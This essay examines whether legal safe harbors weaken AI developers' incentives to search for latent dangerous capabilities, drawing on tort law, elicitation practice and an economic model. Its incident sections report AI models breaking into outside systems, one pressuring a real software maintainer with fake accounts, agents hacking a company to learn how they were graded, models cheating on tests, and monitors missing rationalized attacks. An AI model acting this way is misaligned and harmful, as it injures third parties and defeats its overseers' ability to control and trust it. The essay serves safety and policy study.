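# Do compliance safe harbors reduce developers' incentive to search for latent dangerous capabilities?

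## What a liability safe harbor is and why it might discourage search

A liability safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. For AI developers, the usual proposed condition is following a recognized risk framework, a published set of procedures for finding and limiting the harm their models could do. A related rule protects a developer if nobody could have discovered the danger when it released the model. Legal writers have favored safe harbors in many fields because they replace a vague standard, such as "reasonable care", with conditions a company can check in advance. Critics of safe harbors for AI worry that a developer may see little reason to pay people to look for undiscovered dangers if it is protected from lawsuits whether or not it finds them.

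### The liability that a safe harbor would displace

These lawsuits are mostly tort suits. A tort is an act or omission that causes a harm for which the law gives a remedy. In the United States, most tort law is state law that judges have developed case by case. One common tort is negligence, which is causing harm through a lack of reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the plaintiff (the person suing) must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty, breached it, and caused a legally recognized injury. Defendants are typically liable only for injuries they could reasonably have anticipated, which is an important limit for dangers nobody has seen before.

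Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. US courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas as examples. According to the paper, developing the most powerful AI systems could conceivably join the list, though courts are reluctant to add to it.

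Defective products fall under a separate body of law, product liability. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body that writes influential summaries of judge-made law, endorsed liability for sellers of unreasonably dangerous products even if the seller had taken all possible care. Its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* later replaced that single rule with three categories of defect. CALI's textbook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reproduces the wording. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a faulty bolt in one truck. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving that design out makes the product not reasonably safe. The test for a warning defect is the same, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative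 design. Only the manufacturing category ignores how much care the seller took. Design and warning claims depend on which risks were foreseeable, so they come close to negligence. A dangerous capability in an AI model would normally fall under design or warning, because every copy of the model shares it.

Whether an AI model is a "product" remains unsettled. The trial court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first major tort suit over this kind of chatbot, ruled in 2025 that it is. But products liability covers only what a company sells or distributes, as Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so it excludes a model that runs solely inside the developer's own systems. One such model has already escaped and hacked into another company. Negligence law also covers internal models, so it is the working default for AI developers in the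 United States.

### Dangers the developer has not seen

A latent dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do, or that someone can make it do, that its developer has not yet observed. Suppose a company asks its new model to write a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself from machine to machine, and the model produces code that does not run. The company releases the model, and some months later a criminal connects it to software that lets it run and correct its own code. It then produces a working worm. The model could have done this on the day of release, so the capability was latent until the criminal tried.

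Search means paid effort to find such capabilities, beyond what normal development would reveal. Much of it is elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do, for example with better prompts, tools or further training. Outsiders can search too, but Ramakrishnan argues that society depends on developers to an extraordinary degree, because their companies hold so much of the leading expertise and technology, and because some of the gravest risks, such as help with making biological weapons, are not yet well understood. If a legal rule makes developers search less, few others could make up the difference.

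### Forms of protection, from weak to strong

Meeting every official standard may not help a company defend itself in court. Justice Mundy (2023), announcing the judgment of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, concluded that evidence of compliance with industry and government safety standards remains inadmissible in that state's strict products liability cases.

More commonly, compliance counts only as evidence of care. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, a law review article, reports that courts have traditionally treated violating a safety standard as negligence in itself, but complying with one as just one factor to weigh, because they see official standards as a minimum. Today, a developer can tell a jury that it followed a risk framework, but the jury can still decide that a reasonable company would have done more.

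A rebuttable presumption goes further. The court assumes that the compliant company is not liable, and the plaintiff has to overturn that assumption. Texas has had such a rule for product makers since 2003, and Justice Lehrmann's opinion in *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn* shows how much it can protect a company. Milburn was riding in the third-row middle seat of a Honda minivan, where the belt has a detachable anchor so the seat can fold flat. With the anchor unlatched, she fastened the belt across her chest but not her lap. A pickup truck hit the van, and her injuries left her quadriplegic. The jury found Honda negligent, and the trial court ordered it to pay just under $26 million. The Texas Supreme Court reversed because federal standards expressly allowed the belt design and, in its view, Milburn had not shown those standards to be inadequate.

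Two details of the case bear on search. Honda had run no study of whether passengers could use the belt correctly in that vehicle, on the ground that the technology was not new. Milburn's lawyers ran two such studies, whose methods Honda disputed, and 50 of the 53 people in them fastened the unanchored belt wrongly. Yet the presumption did not require Honda to have looked. The statute does let a plaintiff defeat the presumption by proving that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government, but a manufacturer that never ran a study has no results to withhold. (The protection also has a limit by type of defect: under the statutory text in FindLaw's *Compliance with Government Standards*, it does not extend to manufacturing flaws.)

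An affirmative defense is a ground on which the defendant wins even if the plaintiff proves every element of the claim. The defendant must raise and prove it. It can be hard to distinguish from a presumption, and in the Honda case the parties treated the presumption as an affirmative defense with an exception. The important difference is that under a presumption like the Texas one, the plaintiff can still argue that the standard itself is inadequate, while under a complete compliance defense, the developer wins by proving it followed the framework, however poor the framework was.

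Caps on damages instead limit how much a developer must pay, without changing whether it is at fault. Their effect depends on where the legislature sets them. A cap may make no difference for a small injury, but in a catastrophe a low cap may be worth more to a developer than any defense, because it protects careless companies as well as careful ones.

Full immunity blocks a liability claim outright. A familiar American example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a similarly unconditional shield would be a mistake for the leading AI companies. They are more open to giving a company immunity if it complies with certain regulations or standards, but they warn that this would weaken the incentive to go beyond those requirements and could keep safety practice from improving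 while the science is still at an early stage.

"Safe harbor" also refers to a separate proposal for protecting outside researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. In NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a US government report, some commenters doubted that AI companies should be protected from liability for harm their systems cause, while a number wanted protection for researchers.

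### "We followed the framework" and "nobody could have known"

A developer might invoke two different defenses after a latent capability causes harm. With a compliance defense, it argues that it followed a law, standard or recognized risk framework, and the court compares its conduct with the written requirements. With a development-risk defense, which US lawyers call "state of the art", it argues that nobody could have found the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and the court has to decide what was discoverable on the day of release. A company could win on compliance even if a competent outsider would have quickly found the danger with a test the framework didn't require. It could also win on undiscoverability without having followed any framework.

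Ordinary negligence law already gives developers limited protection, since compliance counts as evidence of reasonable care and unforeseeable injuries usually fall outside liability. Scholars disagree about how much protection this gives. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to ask only whether a company used well-established safety practices, and not whether it should have built such a system at all given the state of knowledge. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the decision to release a poorly understood model as careless, and that a jury would be unlikely to sympathize with a company that pleaded unpredictability. He found no case in which an AI developer had answered a complaint about a model's dangerously misaligned behavior by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. Developers have instead said that they took reasonable precautions.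 For instance, when the family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, blaming its chatbot for the teenager's suicide, the company defended itself by pointing to the thoroughness of its testing.

### Why protection might reduce search

The objection to safe harbors rests on three claims. First, searching for dangerous capabilities costs money because it takes staff and computing time and delays a release. Second, a developer that finds a danger has to fix it, warn people or hold the model back. If it does none of these, its knowledge can expose it to punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish egregious conduct. Third, a developer protected by a safe harbor gains nothing from the finding, because the lawsuits it would avoid by fixing the danger would have failed anyway.

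Weil similarly argues that prescriptive regulation gives companies reason to meet the listed requirements but little reason to exceed them, whereas liability rewards them for dealing with risks that regulators did not anticipate. Latent capabilities are very often such risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy (2026)*, a paper on AI insurance, also warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification, calling this a crude substitute for liability insurance.

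A developer protected by a safe harbor can still have a reason to search, though. A company whose model harms its own customers can lose them, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the payouts do. The objection is strongest when the victims are not customers, such as the owners of machines infected by a worm, because they have no business to take elsewhere. It also applies only if the framework does not require the search in question, because a developer that skips a required search loses the shield.

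### Why protection might increase search

The case for protection begins with the fact that a developer's test records can help either side in court. The developer can cite them as proof of reasonable care, but Ramakrishnan notes that they may also help a plaintiff prove that the model was capable of causing the harm and that the company knew about the risk. Suits over toxic substances have long shown this pattern. In many of those older industries, regulators push companies to test anyway, but he sees no comparable regime for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports evidence of similar behavior in cyber insurance, where investigation findings are buried for fear of creating evidence of negligence. A developer with the same fear may test less, or it may test but write less down, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

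On this view, a safe harbor can reward companies for candor. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* describes a version in which companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them can receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in serious or bad-faith cases. This protection depends on looking for violations and reporting them, which a certificate of compliance alone does not necessarily require.

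However, ignorance of a danger also carries legal risk under negligence law. Several complaints against OpenAI allege that it compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, and a company with no records would have little evidence to rebut such a claim before a jury. Companies therefore have reason to fear both creating records and looking careless, and it is not obvious which fear is stronger in a given company.

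It is also unclear whether strict liability, which holds a developer liable even if it was careful, would help. Van der Merwe and colleagues listed it as one possible solution, along with a legal duty to investigate and a rule that investigating counts as evidence of care. Ramakrishnan, writing alone two years later, considers strict liability a partial solution at most. Proof that a company knew of a danger would still raise punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. And because plaintiffs would no longer have to prove carelessness, creating evidence that the model caused the harm would expose a developer to an even greater risk of liability.

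### Less search than under which rule?

Whether a safe harbor reduces search can depend on what it is compared with. Present US law mainly applies a negligence standard and treats compliance as evidence. Compared with that, a safe harbor that demands serious testing might increase search at a company that now does little, but reduce it at a company that would otherwise have gone well past the framework out of fear of a jury. Present law also varies by state. In Pennsylvania, a jury in a strict products liability case may not hear about compliance, while in Texas a defendant can win by showing compliance with federal product standards.

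Strict liability is a more demanding baseline. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has proposed a template bill that would impose it on developers of the most advanced models while leaving existing negligence and product claims in place. Weil argues that a company facing strict liability would invest in precaution until another dollar spent prevented less than a dollar of harm. Compared with that ideal, almost any liability shield seems to weaken the incentive to search, unless fear of creating evidence also suppresses a good deal of search under strict liability.

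Ramakrishnan ultimately prefers a direct legal duty to investigate, with independent parties empowered to check that developers do it properly. When someone enforces such a duty, how much developers search depends much less on who can sue whom afterwards.

The comparison also has to specify the kind of search. If a framework lists only certain tests, a safe harbor may encourage those tests and discourage others. A company could then run more tests overall while putting less effort into finding dangers the listed tests don't cover.

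## How developers look for dangerous capabilities

A developer starts a search by deciding what to look for. OpenAI's internal risk rules, the Preparedness Framework, cover three categories of severe danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report how the company tested its gpt-oss model for dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it. They left out self-improvement because they judged the model to be far from the company's threshold. Choosing a threat takes little effort, but it limits the rest of the search, because a team will find a danger that isn't on its list only by accident.

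### Tests and ordinary prompts

The developer then uses existing tests or builds its own. Using public tests takes less work, but their answers may be online, where a model can learn them in training or look them up. To avoid this, OpenAI asked PhD biologists to write out laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online. The biologists then wrote questions about what would happen if someone got a step wrong. After quality checks, the team had 52 procedures with three questions each, and 12 PhD biologists answered one question per procedure to set a human baseline.

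Most of the expense of such a test is specialists' time, which the developer has to pay for again when the test needs replacing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentator's reading of Anthropic's assessment of its own models, reports that the company's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning that the models now score too high for the tests to rule out a dangerous level of capability.

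Running the model with ordinary prompts is the easiest step, but it can badly understate what the model can do. On an OpenAI test covering the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. With ordinary prompts, the release version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and gave the model more practice in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

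Broken tools can hide an ability too. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports reviewing 6,390 records of its own tests and finding both refusals and tool faults. Many such records are equivalent to dozens of pages, so they take a long time to read. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if the model cheats, and AISI (2026) found models cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

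### More tools and more computing time

The next step is to give the model better tools and let it work for longer. Testers often measure how long a model works in tokens, the words and pieces of words that it reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests in which AISI and Irregular, a security testing company, each ran some of their private hacking tasks on models released through November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and provided a tool that let the models keep track of more of their earlier work. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Testers who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

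An attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's attempts ranged from under $1 to nearly $100. At AISI's average, 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost around $10,000, a very small expense for a large developer. But every doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs about twice as much as the one before.

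A later AISI study, *More compute, more capability*, extended the method to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. For hacking, it measured the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length for the best models from about 2 hours to 14. On software engineering tasks, an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On a healthcare test, every model's performance leveled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak.

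This makes a low score in hacking harder to trust than a low score in medicine. If the score is still rising when the test ends, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. An AI agent uses millions of tokens on a task that would take a person an hour, and billions on a week's work, so a token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

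### Training the model further

Some attackers can go beyond prompts and tools. Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that determine its behavior and train it further. OpenAI therefore did this itself before attackers could. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

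OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal collections. They also had another model plant errors in published lab procedures so that gpt-oss could practice finding them. Its scores rose substantially on many biology tests, mostly because it had stopped refusing and could browse. It still fell short of human experts at correcting lab procedures. On outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3, another OpenAI model, which the company had already rated below its "High" danger level.

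Cybersecurity training, which used 264 challenges from hacking competitions, achieved much less. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated networks without hints. It mostly failed for mundane reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early. Three other methods, including picking the best of several attempted moves, added no more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached "High" in either field before OpenAI released it.

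The study has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not put back the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A better-prepared attacker might get further. The model they studied also dates from 2025. AISI reports that until late 2025 extra budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests, but that newer models gain much more from it. So even if a step found little in a developer's last model, it may find more in the next.

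### Outside experts and the decision to stop

Outside experts may have skills that a developer lacks, and they have less reason than the developer to hope for a reassuring result. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to that of its own employees. According to Kanehiro Akinai's Japanese news report (2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic gave them company hardware and office space. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran earlier with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

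Published salaries or fees for this work are hard to find, but the delay is easier to estimate. Anthropic published its risk report in mid-August 2026, and METR's reviews of two sections appeared on October 20 and November 5. A company that held back a model until such a review was complete could lose two or three months, which is a long time when competitors release new models often.

Outside evaluators also see trade secrets, which can limit what they publish. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence behind them.

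Developers have no agreed rule for when to stop testing. AISI checks whether larger budgets still let a model do more, and it has released a free tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Irregular suggests tracking the average cost per success, which is high at small budgets, falls as the model begins to solve tasks, and rises again once extra time only prolongs attempts that will fail. Both methods can help a developer decide when to end a particular test, but they can't show whether it chose the right threats or whether better tools would raise the scores again.

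Even after a search is finished, it may be debatable whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Dangers that surfaced late

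In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems in January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how the company missed this for months although the evidence was in its own files. The model was taking a hacking test that a partner had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and the connection was real. In July Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have gone online, and found three break-ins. The AI agent it used to select the records had overlooked some. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and scanning them revealed the January case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records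 and found nothing else as serious.

So the company learned of the fourth break-in partly because an outsider had asked to see its files. It was able to search 481 million records once it had a reason to, which suggests that it had missed the break-in earlier more from lack of attention than from lack of technology.

Another case came to light in July 2026, when AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The test's scoring did not reveal this. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security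 team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why this had happened. The researchers replayed the exercise in a simulation, with another system generating the outside world's responses. Mythos 5 worked from a summary of its earlier progress, to which they added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. When they questioned the model separately about its targets, after about four edits it answered more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm someone real. Yet with all 16 edits, it kept attacking in every run they observed. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

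Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked despite stating, when asked, that this would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

These results are a problem for any developer that tests models by asking questions, because Mythos 5 could have answered questions about acceptable conduct correctly and then acted unacceptably in the middle of a long task. Monitoring may not catch the problem either. The model often justified its attacks with poor arguments that its targets were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the behavior, because this reasoning made it look legitimate. Models can also sometimes recognize that they are being tested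 and act differently, which makes good behavior in a simulation weaker evidence of good behavior in use.

Anthropic's risk assessment faces similar difficulties. The company argued that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. The three METR reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions.

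Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some of the same worries among its limitations, namely that the company's models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. She also argues that it is hard to tell whether good scores on companies' alignment tests reflect good aims or only training to do well on such tests.

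### Three classes of capability

Dangerous capabilities fall into three classes, according to what it would take to find them before release.

*Standard-test capabilities* appear in the tests that developers already run. A hacking task that a model solves within the usual token budget belongs here.

*Costly-search capabilities* appear only if the developer pays for a larger search than usual. For a developer whose usual budget is under 10 million tokens, the clearest example is the tasks that AISI's models solved only with more than that. Another is the biological skill that emerged from gpt-oss after extra training. Anthropic's January break-in also fits, because the evidence existed and finding it only required looking through enough records.

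*Unfindable capabilities* are those that no existing method could detect, whatever the budget. Nobody can confidently identify a current example, but an ability that a model hid from its testers would qualify, and one that depends on a tool not yet invented might too.

The boundaries change as search methods improve. A technique that was expensive last year may be routine now, and a new method can make it possible to find a capability that earlier methods could not. The boundaries also depend on the developer's resources, since a search that OpenAI can easily afford may be too expensive for a start-up. Courts have their own standard for what a company could have discovered, which may differ from this one.

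Liability has the most influence on the search for costly-search capabilities, because there the developer has a real choice. It can pay for the longer runs, the retraining and the outside experts, or it can release the model without them. A safe harbor that protects the developer either way removes one reason to pay for the search. Liability has less influence on the search for the other two kinds. A developer will find standard-test capabilities whatever the law provides, so the law mainly affects what it does about them. With unfindable capabilities, the threat of a lawsuit may lead a company to delay a release or fund research into better methods, but it cannot make today's tests detect them.

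### Reasons to search without a threat of lawsuits

Developers have reasons besides liability to look for dangerous capabilities. The most dependable may be that they sell capability. A company that wants to advertise a model's programming skill will test it hard on long software tasks, and will also learn a lot about the model's skill at hacking. The product budget then covers much of the cost of elicitation.

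Reputation matters too, particularly to companies that present themselves as careful. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the AI writer Mowshowitz, reproduces a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei lists safety measures that he says cost the company a great deal commercially. By his account, these include strict biological safeguards, adopted partly because of worrying results in trials of how much the models help people with biology. If he is right, a developer looked for a danger that mostly threatened strangers, found it, and accepted a loss of business to address it. Mowshowitz agrees that the measures were costly, but suspects that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. Calvin had pointed out that Anthropic also dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give adequate assurances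 about risk.

Staff can also push a company to test thoroughly. Cotra reports that a number of researchers and leaders in the industry now think the danger of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development. Employees who believe that are likely to want such testing, and a company that ignores them may lose people it would struggle to replace.

Developers also have their own systems to protect. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Agents that do this to another company could do it to their developer, and their cheating also makes the developer's measurements unreliable. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that they slowed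 some of their training after the recent incidents to improve safety.

These motives leave some dangers poorly covered. Few customers will pay extra for a better estimate of how much a model could help someone spread a disease. Concern for reputation motivates a developer only if people can trace harm to its model, and a criminal running a downloaded copy has no reason to reveal which model it is. A company worried about its own network will study whether an agent can break out of a test, but it has less reason to study what a persistent attacker could make the same agent do to a hospital. Coverage is worst for costly-search capabilities that have little commercial use and mainly hurt outsiders, especially at small companies with no safety staff and little reputation to lose.

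## What a search is worth to a developer under each liability rule

A developer has to decide whether to pay for a search before it knows whether there is anything to find. Economists treat this as a decision about buying information. The standard analysis, Steven Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), considers an injurer (anyone whose activity might harm others) that does not know how dangerous its activity is. The injurer can pay to find out. Either way, it then chooses its level of care, which is how much it spends on precautions.

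The value of the information from a search is the expected cost of acting without it minus the expected cost of acting with it. An expected cost is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. The social value of a search counts everyone's costs, while the private value counts only the developer's. Neither value includes the cost of the search itself, so a developer that cares only about money will search if the private value exceeds that cost. The social and private values can be equal or very different, depending on the liability rule.

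### An example, before any law applies

Suppose a new AI model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous model released without extra safeguards causes $500 million of harm. Safeguards cost $40 million and reduce the harm to $50 million. A safe model causes no harm. A search reveals with certainty whether the model is dangerous, and the model is profitable enough to release either way.

If the developer releases the model without a search or safeguards, the expected harm is 5% of $500 million, or $25 million. If it skips the search but installs safeguards just in case, it spends $40 million and still leaves an expected harm of $2.5 million, for a total of $42.5 million. Going without safeguards is cheaper, so the lowest expected cost to society without a search is $25 million.

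After a search, the developer can install safeguards only if the model needs them. In the 95% of cases where the model is safe, the cost is zero. In the other 5%, society bears $40 million for safeguards and $50 million of remaining harm instead of $500 million of harm, which saves $410 million. The expected cost with a search is therefore 5% of $90 million, or $4.5 million. Without a search it is $25 million, so the social value of search is $20.5 million.

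The same calculation works for other numbers. Write *p* for the probability of danger, *H* for the harm without safeguards, *h* for the harm with them, and *s* for what they cost. The social value of search is then

min(*pH*, *s* + *ph*) − *p* × min(*H*, *s* + *h*),

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts.

*Liability for Unknown Risks*, by Faure, Visscher and Weber, describes two ways information can save an injurer money. If the injurer learns that its activity is more dangerous than it thought, it can add precautions that are worth their cost. If it learns that the activity is safer, it can drop precautions it would otherwise have taken as a hedge. In Shavell's general analysis, an uninformed injurer takes moderate care, so it can gain from either discovery. In this example, the uninformed developer uses no safeguards, so it saves nothing by learning that its activity is safer.

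### Strict liability

A strictly liable developer bears both the harm and the cost of any safeguards, so its costs are the same as society's. Acting uninformed costs it $25 million and acting informed costs it $4.5 million, so search is worth the difference, $20.5 million.

This is why economists often use strict liability as a benchmark. The developer will pay for a search that costs $15 million and refuse one that costs $30 million, and both decisions are right for society. A court doesn't have to decide how much searching was reasonable, because the developer makes that judgment itself.

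The match can fail if other companies benefit from the search. Suppose a developer has four competitors that built their models in much the same way, and its search would let them learn whether their models share the danger. If each model poses the same risk, the search is worth five times as much to society, or $102.5 million, but still only $20.5 million to the developer that pays for it. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997), a survey of the economics of tort law, reports a similar concern about safety research in general. Some scholars it cites think it may be better to put full liability on the company best placed to do the research than to divide liability among all the companies that might have caused the harm.

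Secrecy can also distort a seller's incentive to test. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee studies harm that nobody can know about until some consumers have suffered it. She finds that a strictly liable seller may test too much in secret, to drop or repair a harmful product before the public notices, or too little, because a whistle-blower could leak a bad result.

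### Negligence, if courts ask what the developer should have known

Under negligence, the value of a search to a developer depends heavily on what the court assumes the developer knew. Courts can judge by constructive knowledge, treating a developer as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. Suppose a search would have cost $10 million. Since it was worth $20.5 million to society, a reasonable developer would have run it, found any danger and installed the safeguards.

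A developer that skips the search and releases a dangerous model without safeguards is therefore negligent and pays the full $500 million. Its expected cost is $25 million, as under strict liability. A developer that searches, finds the danger and spends $40 million on safeguards has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing for the remaining $50 million of harm. Its expected cost is 5% of $40 million, or $2 million, so the search is worth $23 million to it.

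Search is worth $2.5 million more to the developer than to society. The difference is the expected harm that safeguards fail to prevent. By searching, the developer both reduces the harm and avoids paying for what remains, which victims now bear.

The developer's incentive depends on whether the search is worth its cost. If it would have cost $30 million, a reasonable developer would not have run it, and the court would find no fault in a company that released the model without looking. Searching would then save the developer nothing, and could even cost it $2 million on average if the court would judge the developer by what it found. The court therefore has to estimate what a search would have cost and what it was likely to achieve, and a small error near the $20.5 million threshold can completely change the developer's incentive.

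If courts always assume that the developer should have searched, however expensive the search, the private value stays at $23 million. A developer would then pay $22 million for a search that saves society only $20.5 million. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell and his co-author Louis Kaplow had this version of negligence in mind when they argued that negligence gives companies too much reason to gather information.

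The excess may be smaller than it looks. Ben-Shahar describes a correction by the legal scholars Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan, who pointed out that a negligent defendant should pay only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. In Kahan's illustration, the owner of a sports field builds a 9-foot fence when it should have been 10 feet high. The owner is liable for balls that fly over between 9 and 10 feet, but not for higher ones, which would have cleared the proper fence too. On this view, a developer that wrongly omitted safeguards should pay $450 million, because $50 million of harm would have happened even with them. Its expected cost of acting uninformed falls to $22.5 million, and search is worth $20.5 million, the same as under strict liability.

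Ben-Shahar would excuse only risks that were too expensive to foresee, which in the example means dangers that would have cost more than $20.5 million to find. Faure and colleagues add that courts should expect more knowledge from injurers that can get it cheaply. A court could reasonably fault a leading AI company for skipping a test but excuse a start-up for skipping the same test, because the leading company already had the staff and computers to run it.

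### Negligence, if only actual knowledge counts

Now suppose that courts consider only what the developer actually knew. A developer that never searched knew only that there was a 5% chance of danger. Given that information, leaving out safeguards was sensible because the expected cost was $25 million, compared with $42.5 million with safeguards. The developer therefore took reasonable care and owes nothing, so its own expected cost is zero.

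Searching leaves a developer worse off, because if it finds a danger, it has to spend $40 million on safeguards or face liability for $500 million of harm. The expected cost is $2 million, so the private value of search is minus $2 million. This developer would turn down a search even if somebody else paid for it. Society still loses $20.5 million in expectation when nobody searches.

However, this result depends on what a reasonable but uninformed developer would do. If the chance of danger rises from 5% to 10%, releasing without safeguards has an expected cost of $50 million. Installing safeguards without searching first costs $45 million, including the expected remaining harm, so a court should expect even an uninformed developer to have them. That developer spends $40 million on safeguards. A developer that searches needs them in only a tenth of cases and spends $4 million on average.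 Search is now worth $36 million to the developer, the same as its value to society.

Under an actual-knowledge rule, a developer will search if the results might let it avoid precautions it would otherwise have to take, a saving that the original example sets to zero. It won't search to learn that it needs more precautions. The rule does the most damage where a model is presumed safe until someone shows otherwise, as is often the case for a capability that nobody has yet observed.

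### Developers that cannot pay, or that nobody sues

Under strict liability, with the same 5% chance of danger, a developer with only $100 million loses all of it if it skips the search and releases a dangerous model. Its expected cost without a search is therefore $5 million. If it searches and finds the danger, it spends $40 million on safeguards and pays $50 million for the remaining harm, which leaves it with $10 million. Its expected cost when it acts on what the search finds is $4.5 million, as before. The search is worth $0.5 million to this developer, about a fortieth of the search's social value.

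The developer ignores most of the harm it might cause because it could never pay for it. If it had $300 million in assets, search would be worth $10.5 million. If it had $90 million or less, search would be worth nothing, since discovering the danger could not save it any money. Large companies can have the same problem, because a large enough catastrophe would exceed any developer's assets. A cap on damages has the same effect. If a legislature capped liability at $100 million, search would be worth $0.5 million even to a company with billions.

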